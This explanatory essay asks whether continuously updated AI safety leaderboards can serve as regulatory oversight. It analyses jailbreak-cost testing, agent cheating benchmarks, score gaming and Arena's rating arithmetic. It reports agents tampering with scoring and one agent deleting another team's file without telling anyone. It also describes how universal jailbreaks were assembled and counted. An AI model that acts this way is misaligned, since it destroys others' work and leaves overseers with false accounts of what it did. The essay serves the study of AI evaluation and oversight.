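# Can continuously updated public leaderboards serve as regulatory oversight of AI?

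## What a living leaderboard is, and what regulatory oversight requires

A living leaderboard is a public table of AI test results that its operators update when they revise the tests or when new models appear. The best-known ones rank models by ability in areas such as mathematics or programming. In 2026 several organisations published safety leaderboards, which score models on behaviour such as how readily they help someone make a chemical weapon or how often they cheat at their work.

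Companies release new models every few months, while legislatures can take years to pass a law, which raises the question of whether leaderboards could do some of a regulator's job. A leaderboard could be a substitute for regulation, with publicity replacing fines and orders, or an input that a regulator weighs alongside other evidence. Much less has to be true for a leaderboard to be a useful input than a safe substitute.

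### How a model gets onto the table

Behind every score is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice. Others allow open-ended answers, and then a second AI model often does the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to define precisely, before they run anything, what they mean to measure, because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the result. (The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.)

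One example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup whose researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them and publish the results. One benchmark gives ordinary jobs to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and is listed with 19 other models. On another benchmark, attackers try to get past the model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of success. The model's page is dated 17 November 2026 and lists 16 results.

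Anyone can read those numbers, but Gray Swan keeps the test items private. Test items that developers cannot see, and so cannot train or tune a model on, are called a held-out set. A held-out set is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Contamination can raise a model's score above what it would get on unseen questions.

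The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) is building a government leaderboard that takes the same precaution. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. It plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from one model.

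People rarely use a bare model. They use a deployed system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and settings. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives safety examples: developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen users' messages and the model's replies with filters, and run monitors that check its reasoning before a reply goes out. Refusal training changes the model itself, but a company can add or remove the filters and monitors without changing the model, so two products built on the same model can deserve different scores.

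### Five functions of oversight

Regulatory oversight is supervision by a body with legal authority. The work comes down to five functions:

1. setting a requirement;
2. finding out whether a product meets it;
3. compelling information from a company that would rather keep it;
4. imposing consequences, such as a fine or an order to stop selling;
5. hearing a challenge from someone who thinks the decision is wrong.

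Leaderboard operators can do much of the fact-finding on their own. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out that a requirement nobody can check gives no effective protection. They went through two checklists for governments that buy AI systems and asked which items experts could verify. They conclude that monitoring a specific metric is relatively easy once someone has chosen it. But the Canadian checklist also requires lawfully collected data and a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable, and querying a model would not show an outsider whether its owner has such a plan.

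Leaderboards perform the other four functions less well. An operator can propose a requirement, as FAR.AI did when it published a minimal standard for safeguards alongside its ranking, but no developer has to meet it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a public scorecard, has the same limit. It recommends that OpenAI make its safety thresholds "externally enforceable" and commit to notifying authorities when a risk crosses one, but this requires an authority to enforce the thresholds and receive the notifications.

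Leaderboard operators have no power to compel information. They can test only what a company sells or hands over, which leaves out models that the company so far uses only internally. They can publish their results, but any consequences depend on how customers, investors, journalists and officials react. Gray Swan keeps a public changelog and invites readers to report errors, but it handles complaints about its own work, whereas a regulated company can usually take a complaint about its regulator to a court.

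### Audits, licences, certificates and incident reports

People sometimes use these words loosely for anything that checks an AI system, and the differences matter for what a leaderboard can replace.

An audit examines a particular organisation or product against stated criteria, often with access to internal records. A leaderboard repeatedly applies one outside test to many products. A licence is permission without which a product cannot lawfully be sold, but a model can go on sale without a place on any leaderboard. A certificate states that a product meets a standard, and leaderboard operators tend to reject that reading of their results. FAR.AI calls its ranking a floor and writes that a model it failed to break "is not certified secure". NIST warns in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* that its results are not an endorsement of any product and that readers should not expect similar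 performance on new data and tasks.

An incident report records something that went wrong in actual use, so it is the closest thing to direct evidence of harm, but it comes only after the failure. A leaderboard can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it, though that weakness might never have mattered outside the test.

### The case for leaderboards

The obvious attraction of a living leaderboard is its speed. Gray Swan's tracker had results for GPT-6.2 Astra within about two weeks of the date on the model's page, and no legislature works that fast. The advantage is smaller for testing before release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. A leaderboard operator can take longer after release, but by then the public has the model too.

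Being able to compare developers' models may matter more than speed. FAR.AI observes that developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms, by comparing a model with its predecessor. A buyer can learn from this that the product improved, but not whether it is good. FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four companies' models and found that the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold, which no developer could have found by testing only its own products.

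The comparison holds only within one leaderboard, though. FAR.AI reports dollars per successful attack method and Gray Swan reports percentages of attempts, and neither figure can be converted into the other. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Fair comparison is difficult even within one leaderboard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers by the same rules, but warns that identical questions can mislead when the aim is to learn what a model is capable of, since wording that suits one model may make another perform poorly.

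Testing is also cheaper than sending inspectors into companies, because software can generate the questions and grade the answers. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts this way. But the saving may shrink. Axios reports that accurate tests of models' security skills are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more computing power.

Leaderboards' reach is the advantage that regulators find hardest to match. A tester needs an account with the developer or, for an open-weight model, just the published parameters, which anyone can download and run. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Gray Swan's results, notes that they cover open models from Nvidia and from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, and that most public safety data otherwise comes from developers' own evaluations. Governments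 can also test models this way. NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)* page lists a joint British and American assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, although neither government licenses Moonshot.

### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is the fullest early argument for continual public measurement. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and that gathering experts whenever a problem came up was too slow. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to reveal changes.

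Whittlestone and Clark's main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits and argue that governments could run such tests continuously. They see a need for this because companies adjust AI products and feed them new data after they go on sale, so a system that satisfied a rule in March may break it by June.

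They also wanted rankings. A government could publish an index of the fairest systems, which would inform buyers, encourage companies to compete for the top place, and deter them from releasing systems that would rank badly. Their model was Energy Star, the American energy-efficiency label. This part of the proposal is closer to the substitute role, and the paper speaks of intervening with "a lighter touch than regulation". But most of the proposal is about inputs to regulation, since testing whether deployed systems conform to regulation presupposes that regulation exists.

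Whittlestone and Clark proposed giving government testers only the access an ordinary customer has, and explicitly declined to ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. That makes the scheme easy to start, but it does not perform the third function, compelling information. They also wanted governments to set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, with outside groups doing some of the work. They predicted that if governments held back, the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests. Five years later, a startup and a nonprofit run the two safety leaderboards described above, and NIST's own is at an early stage. The prediction alone is not evidence that commercial interests have shaped the private leaderboards.

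### Six premises

The claim that leaderboards can serve as oversight combines six separate claims. Each can be false even if the others are true, and the two roles depend on them to different degrees.

| Premise | As a substitute | As an input |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score measures what the rule protects | Needed in full | Needed roughly: the score must point a regulator to the right products |
| 2. Nobody can raise the score more cheaply than the property itself | Needed in full | Helpful; a regulator can retest, or demand records, when a score looks too good |
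| 3. The test stays secret yet open to challenge | Both halves needed | Secrecy needed; an agency or court can hear the challenge |
| 4. The tested system is the one in use | Needed in full | Needed, but a regulator can require the developer to disclose changes |
| 5. The tester is independent | Needed in full | Less critical if the regulator knows the tester's interests and checks the work |
| 6. A bad score has consequences | Needed in full | Not needed from the leaderboard; the regulator supplies them |

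The second premise is about gaming, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in the property it is meant to measure. The third contains a conflict, because a developer who wants to dispute a score will ask to see the questions, and once the developer has seen them they are no longer held out.

Almost every concession in the right-hand column depends on a regulator who can demand documents, run tests and issue orders. Without those powers, the input role becomes nearly as demanding as the substitute role, because nobody can make up for a weak score. The input role also needs someone in government whose job includes reading the leaderboard. Whittlestone and Clark thought their own proposal would naturally fail if the measurement body never quite connected to the officials who make decisions.

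Bad scores are stronger evidence than good ones. If testers break a model's safeguards, then barring an error in the test, those safeguards can be broken, but if testers fail, a better attacker might still succeed. A regulator using a leaderboard as an input can rely mostly on the bad scores, as reasons to investigate, while the public, if it has only the leaderboard, has to trust the good scores too.

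### A bad score and a developer who does nothing

In FAR.AI's July results, attacks that cost $58 to develop worked against one commercial model, Grok 4.5, in every domain tested, including chemical, biological and cyber. Suppose the developer of a model with a similar score reads it and changes nothing. (This is hypothetical, not a claim about how Grok's developer responded.) Who has the authority to act?

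FAR.AI may publish again, more loudly, and may write to officials. It has no authority over the developer.

Customers can leave under their contracts, but they have little reason to do so over this kind of hazard. The likely victims of a chemical attack are not party to the sale, and a customer with innocent purposes may well prefer a model that refuses less. Even if many customers left, the danger would remain as long as the model stayed available, because attackers whom one model refuses will try another. Governments are customers too, and FAR.AI suggests that they make its minimal standard a condition of public purchasing. That would give developers a financial reason to meet the standard, but only if they want government business.

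A company that hosts or resells the model may also drop it under contract, but only if it chooses to. Someone injured by misuse of the model may sue. The published score could help prove that the developer knew of the weakness, but a court acts after the injury, and the claimant has to show that the model contributed to it.

That leaves a public authority, which needs a statute that covers this product and this hazard and provides a remedy. Countries differ in which authorities have such a statute. Even with one, an official could not penalize a developer on the score alone, because FAR.AI's standard is not law. The official must name a legal requirement and show that the developer breached it. The developer would reply that some successful attacks yield nothing dangerous, that the dollar figures are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's own software, and that FAR.AI has deliberately withheld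 some of its attacks. These objections deserve an answer, and the official would probably have to repeat the test and demand the developer's internal results. The leaderboard would still help the official choose which model to examine first, which would save an agency with few testers a lot of work.

Even a successful order has limited effect on an open-weight model, because the authority can stop the developer from distributing the file but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

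## What a safety score measures

A rule about dangerous AI protects people from harms such as a chemical attack or a hacked hospital. Testers can't stage those harms to see whether a model would contribute, so they measure something related, such as whether the model answers a question it should refuse. They choose which questions to ask, how to mark the answers and how to combine the marks into a leaderboard score. The first premise, that the score measures what the rule protects, depends on all of these choices.

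### From a harmful request to a price in dollars

FAR.AI's headline figure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the ranking, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

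The team began with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Two specialists rated each request in the more technical half, and nobody outside the team reviewed the rest. The team then assembled 1,500 candidate attacks, largely from publicly known components. Software combined components at random to make 1,000 of them, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 54 of the 72 counted as universal.

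Three automated graders marked each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and an answer counted against the model only if it met all three thresholds. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. The published counts therefore probably understate how often safeguards fail.

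| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

Each attack in the table was universal in at least one domain, but not necessarily in all five. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain it tested. The technical report contradicts this claim. The team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the $58 attacks did not extend to that domain.

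The figures for the two weaker models are the money spent on testing each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $14,000 figure could not be calculated this way because testing found no universal jailbreaks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a thousand such attacks would work, and Timm and colleagues converted that limit into a dollar amount. If they had tried twice as many attacks and all had failed, the figure would have roughly doubled with no change in the model.

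This design also explains why FAR.AI calls its standard a floor and not a certificate. The team left out categories of attack, including those that adapt to a particular target, and every kind of failure other than misuse. A model can therefore pass and still be unsafe, but one that fails lacks defences that competitors already use.

### Attempts, people and runs

The percentages Gray Swan reports depend on what is being counted. The company keeps its test items private but collects new attacks through public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but 1,179 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once.

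The tracker scores 54 models on chemical and biological misuse by how often a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical weapons is 1.4%, which would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and developers can close their accounts, so the true odds could be higher or lower. A regulator would want to know how often a determined attacker succeeds, which can't be worked out from the per-attempt rate alone.

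*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test runs 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, assigned to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

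Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to InternetUA, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. A model's developer doesn't always predict its rate, though. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

A model's cheating rate also depends partly on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest wording, although stricter wording made four of the models cheat more. If a law capped cheating at 10%, the models' average rate would be over the limit with one set of instructions and under it with another.

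### Measured behaviour and risk

Even a perfectly stable rate would still count cheating, while the public cares about harm. The tracker's figure gives the same weight to a run that ends with a harmless shortcut and a run that destroys a colleague's work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the word "cheating" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. It worries about cheating partly because it can make a model look more capable than it is, and partly because it may mislead users when success is hard to check.

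The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the concern to higher-stakes settings. InternetUA mentions some support for this, an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody has published a way to convert a rate of low-stakes cheating into a probability of serious misbehavior. An agent that cheats in 8% of office tasks does not have an 8% chance of doing something catastrophic, and it is unclear whether halving its cheating rate would halve the chance of catastrophe.

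A jailbreak is similarly far from a weapons attack. For one to lead to the other, someone has to want to commit an attack, choose this model, get past its safeguards, receive a correct answer, learn something they could not easily have found elsewhere, and obtain the materials. FAR.AI measures the third step, getting past the safeguards. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They cite research suggesting that strong models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, which is a reason not to rely on wrong answers for protection.

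In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out three conditions that must hold before a test of dangerous capabilities supports a claim of safety. First, the testers must have thought of every relevant way the system could cause harm. Second, a system that fails the test task must be unable to do the dangerous thing the task stands in for. If there is another route to the same harm, failing the test proves little. Third, the testers must have drawn out everything the system can do. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, given enough expertise. For AI systems acting on their own, they see no current way to justify the second and third, because such a system might find methods that no human tester considered.

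### Sorting benchmarks under a law's categories

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, is the most direct attempt of the three to connect scores to a law. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts first. They tested 18 models. Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher meaning safer, and the dashboard also gives letter grades.

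| Risk in the EU code | What the graded tests contain |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Direct requests for chemical or biological harm (HarmBench); requests specific enough to be of practical use (SOSBench) |
| Cyber offence | Cybercrime and fraud jobs that the model can accept or decline (AgentHarm); requests for offensive tools (CySecBench); requests based on a catalogue of real attackers' methods (CyberSecEval) |
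| Loss of control | Multiple-choice questions on whether the model wants power, resources or survival (Advanced AI Risk) |
| Harmful manipulation | Eleven scores, covering harmful political content, unethical persuasion, manipulative conversation, rewritten history, misattributed quotations, national role models, ratings of political leaders, authoritarian attitudes and, in three of them, human rights |

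The score covers its four categories unevenly. Loss of control, meaning people's loss of the ability to direct or shut down a model, is measured by a single questionnaire. A company's overall score is the plain average of the four categories, so that questionnaire determines a quarter of it. Gray Swan also classifies its cheating test under loss of control, but that test records what agents do rather than how models answer questions. A model could deny any interest in power on the questionnaire and still delete another team's file when acting as an agent.

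There are many tests for manipulation, but some are far removed from the risk the code addresses, which is the deliberate distortion of what large populations or powerful people believe. One test attributes a famous quotation to the wrong person and checks whether the model gives the right name, which seems closer to a test of accuracy.

Even two tests of the same risk can produce very different scores. In the dashboard's worst-case view, which counts only a model's lowest score on each question, Google's models scored 97.2 on HarmBench and 24.6 on SOSBench. The dashboard averages these to 60.9 for the weapons category. A regulator would find Google's safeguards nearly perfect or alarming depending on which test its rule used.

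The same thin coverage affects any index assembled from existing benchmarks, because the benchmarks themselves have gaps. Emmerson and colleagues cite *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 paper by Prandi and colleagues, which matched the questions in existing benchmarks to the EU code and found substantial gaps. A low-risk grade in a thinly covered category may mean only that few people have written tests for it.

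The safety grade also leaves out whether a model answers legitimate security questions. Emmerson and colleagues display the results of a test of this but do not count them. Anthropic's models have the best overall grade but the lowest score on this test, 54.6, while Mistral's have the worst overall grade and the highest score, 98.8. Leaving the test out of the safety grade is reasonable, but a model that refused to write any code would then look perfectly safe on cyber offence. Regulators trying to protect hospitals from hackers would presumably also want the hospitals' security staff to get answers.

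### Averages and worst cases

Emmerson and colleagues grade answers to the original benchmark questions but leave those grades out of the index, because models may have seen the questions in training. The index counts only altered versions of the questions. Four vary the wording or manner of the request, and one places the request in an invented workplace with documents and earlier messages. The average view includes all the altered versions, while the worst-case view takes the model's lowest score on each question and averages those scores.

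Every model's worst-case score was lower than its average, with drops ranging from 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) to 36.6 (Llama 3.1 8B). Some of this is arithmetic, since the lowest of several scores can never exceed their average. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B both averaged about 72, but Llama's worst-case score was 35.8 and Gemma's was 50.3. Both would pass if regulators required an average of 70, but only Gemma would pass if they required a worst-case score of 50.

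Whether a rule should use the worst-case or the average score depends on the hazard. Someone seeking a weapon can rephrase a request until it works, so the worst-case score better reflects what that person will get. The average is a better guide for harms that ordinary users encounter by accident. The worst-case score is also more sensitive to mistakes in the test. A human checker found that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. If an alteration accidentally makes a request harmless, a model that sensibly answers it could lose all the marks for that question under worst-case scoring, whereas averaging would reduce the effect of the error.

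### The weight on capability

The dashboard has a slider for how much a model's general capability should count against it, on the reasoning that a more capable model can do more damage. The formula is

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a capability score from another organisation, Artificial Analysis, and w is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1.

Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60, while model B has 60 and 20. At w = 0, capability doesn't count, and A leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, the combined score is √(s × (100 − c)), where s is safety and c is capability. A then scores √(80 × 40), about 57, and B scores √(60 × 80), about 69. B overtakes A when w exceeds roughly 0.29.

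Suppose a law requires a score of 65. At w = 0, model A is legal and B is not. At w = 0.5 the reverse is true, although neither model has changed. The law would therefore have to fix w, and no experiment can determine the right value, because how much extra safety society wants in return for extra capability is a political judgement.

At w = 0.5, model A could not reach the pass mark of 65 however good its safeguards became, since even a perfect safety score would give it only the square root of 100 × 40, about 63. The pass mark would in effect ban every model with a capability score above about 58. A legislature might want such a ban, but it should know that it is enacting one. It would also be giving Artificial Analysis, whose capability index changes from version to version, some influence over which models are lawful.

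### A rank and a pass mark

Models can be ranked correctly even when their scores contain a good deal of error, provided the error affects all the models in much the same way. But judging whether a model meets a pass mark requires an accurate score.

FAR.AI's results illustrate this. When Timm and colleagues recalculated their costs under many settings, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two models were the hardest, but the dollar amounts varied widely. In a more detailed calculation than the one behind the headline figures, they estimate that breaking Gemini's cyber safeguards costs $581 for an attacker who tries each attack on a few requests before testing it properly, and $6,200 for one who skips that quick check. FAR.AI's tables shade costs from $500 to $5,000 as moderate and anything higher as strong, so the rating of the same safeguards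 depends on which attacker is assumed.

Somebody also has to set the pass mark. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. First place on FAR.AI's table means that a universal jailbreak, if one exists, probably costs more than $14,000 to find by this method. A well-funded terrorist group could afford several times that. FAR.AI's own minimal standard refers to defences that other developers already use, rather than to a sum of money. This makes the standard achievable, but it would be low if the whole industry were careless.

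Even the ranking of companies can change with the test method. The Systemic Risk Index ranks xAI, the developer of Grok, ahead of OpenAI for cyber offence, by 71.2 to 67.9. But FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain for Grok 4.5 and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results may be correct, because the index averages over several of each company's models and alters the requests without using the kind of combined attacks that FAR.AI ran.

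For a regulator who wants leaderboards only as an input, it is mildly encouraging that they agree on the top developers. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the Systemic Risk Index overall, resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks and did best on Gray Swan's cheating test, even though these methods have little in common. But the regulator mainly needs to know whom to investigate, and the leaderboards differ on who ranks last. Mistral is last in the index, Grok 4.5 is last at FAR.AI, which tested no Mistral model, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is last on Gray Swan's test.

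### When the marking is wrong

*Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, by the AI Research Center, describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to re-mark 3,751 entries on its Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025. The software that marked a hard mathematics test had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting. Although the models and questions were unchanged, the correction raised the average score on that test by 4.66 points, substantially changed the order of its top 20, and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

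Judging whether a reply gives meaningful help with a weapon is harder than marking a mathematics answer right or wrong, and people revise their own verdicts. FAR.AI's reviewers took a second, blind look at 84 answers on which the graders and the human labels disagreed, and changed 18 of the human labels.

Hugging Face found the fault and recalculated the scores, as a continuously updated leaderboard should. A ranking can be corrected this way without much harm. But if a regulator had fined developers or ordered products off the market based on the earlier scores, it would have had to reopen those cases.

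### How far disclosure helps

Defenders of leaderboards can reply that most of these problems come from compressing a lot of evidence into one number, and that the solution is to publish the rest of the evidence. The AI Research Center wants every rank to carry a note stating which version of the model was tested, how it was scored, how uncertain the result is and which risks the test leaves out. It treats a rank as a pointer to evidence rather than a finding. Using several metrics also helps. A regulator who sets a minimum score for each test, rather than for the average, will notice when a model scores high on HarmBench but low on SOSBench.

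Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers who rely on test results to publish and justify each assumption behind them. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if they were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart expect many of the assumptions to fail such a review at present. In that case, disclosure would not improve the score, but it would stop people from reading too much into it. The proposal also needs an authority that can halt development, so it makes leaderboards more useful as an input to regulatory oversight but does little to make them a substitute for it.

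The reply seems right for expert readers, but the little evidence there is about the public is mixed. The Systemic Risk Index does much of what the defenders ask. Readers can open each grade to see the tests behind it, switch between average and worst case, and move the capability slider. Emmerson and colleagues let 21 people explore it freely and then asked how well they had understood it. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one overall score is not enough to call an organisation safe. The sample is small, and because the answers are self-reported, actual understanding may well be lower. An agency can require its staff to read the limitations before acting on a score, but if a leaderboard replaced regulation, its effect would depend on readers like these.

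## How developers can raise a score without improving the system

A company that wants a better place on a safety leaderboard can make its model safer, or it can change something that affects only the score. The second premise, that raising the score is never easier than improving the property it measures, fails whenever changing only the score is easier. The best evidence comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. Its main ranking doesn't measure safety, but companies have competed for its top places for years, whereas the safety leaderboards are too new to have attracted much of this competition.

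### Gaming, contamination and luck

Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 5% of attempts in March and 2% in June. The developer may have built better safeguards. The drop may also be due to chance, or to contamination, which means that copies of the test questions ended up in the training data, possibly by accident. Or the developer may have gamed the test by training the model to refuse the particular phrasings these testers often use, which improves the score without improving the safeguards.

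Further testing can help show whether a higher score came from luck, contamination, gaming or real improvement. A lucky gain tends to disappear when someone repeats the test, and a gain from contamination tends to disappear when someone writes new questions. A gain from gaming can survive both checks if the new questions resemble the old ones. A real improvement should also show up on a different test of the same property, written by people with different habits.

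The categories of gaming, contamination and chance overlap. A developer can game a score by deliberately training on leaked questions, which is also contamination, or by running a test ten times and publishing the best result, which exploits chance.

Developers who run a test themselves can also choose favourable conditions. Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported (Reiter, 2025). In Reiter's view, OpenAI had adjusted the benchmark in a way that might be justifiable but made comparison with other companies' models meaningless. FAR.AI and Gray Swan run the tests for their leaderboards themselves, so developers can't choose the conditions.

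### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes Goodhart's wording and applies the popular version to Arena.

A measure can stay useful for a long time after it becomes a target, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, which says it stops being a good measure at that point, is a little too strong. A score usually tracks a property because good engineering raises both. Once the score matters for its own sake, developers look for the easiest ways to raise it, and some of these won't affect the property. How far the score diverges from the property depends on how easy the shortcuts are and how much is at stake.

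A law that penalized low scores would give developers a stronger incentive to raise them. If a model needed a score of 65 to stay on the market, its developer could justify spending millions on the last few points. So a leaderboard's accuracy before such a law is weak evidence that it would be accurate afterward. Today's safety leaderboards agree about which developers do best, but that agreement comes from before any such penalty existed.

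### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena then fits the accumulated votes to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. The formula connects the gap between two scores to the chance of winning a vote:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

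where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Software finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models don't have to meet, because the formula can compare them through opponents they have in common.

Votes are a sample of people's preferences, so every score contains some error. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues derive a standard error of about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That comes to 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

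The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how the model performs. A developer who tests several variants in private and publishes only the best result breaks that assumption, because the best result is partly due to good luck.

### The arithmetic of picking the best result

Suppose a developer submits one model ten times under ten names, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 points, about what 540 votes would give. Each result is equally likely to land above or below the model's true score, so the best result is almost always too high; the chance that all ten land below the true score is 1 in 1,024. If the errors are normally distributed, the best of ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or about 23 points, above the true score. With 27 submissions, the average overstatement rises to 2.0 standard deviations, or 30 points.

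| Submissions of one identical model | Average excess of the best score, error of 15 points | Error of 11 points (1,000 votes) | Error of 6.3 points (3,000 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 23 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 34 | 25 | 14 |

Extra submissions soon bring diminishing returns. In the first column, going from one submission to ten adds 23 points, while going from ten to 50 adds only 11 more. Collecting more votes on each submission reduces the gains throughout the column.

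A 30-point lead means voters prefer the model about 54% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice in ordinary use. But in a crowded ranking, 30 points can move a model up several places.

### What Singh and colleagues found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared in April 2025. Its lead authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena, with co-authors at universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The paper discloses this and explains that the project began with a complaint that a Cohere model seemed to be appearing in too few votes. Cohere's interest is a reason to read the paper's accusations of favouritism carefully, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

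The team combined 2 million head-to-head votes with data on 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's public records leave out unreleased models, so the team also collected 5,864 matchups from its website between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic labs. They couldn't attribute another 14 models, and a model can name the wrong developer.

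Arena publishes scores only for models that people can use, so Meta could compare 27 results that nobody else saw. (Its public entry was itself a version customised to appeal to voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).)

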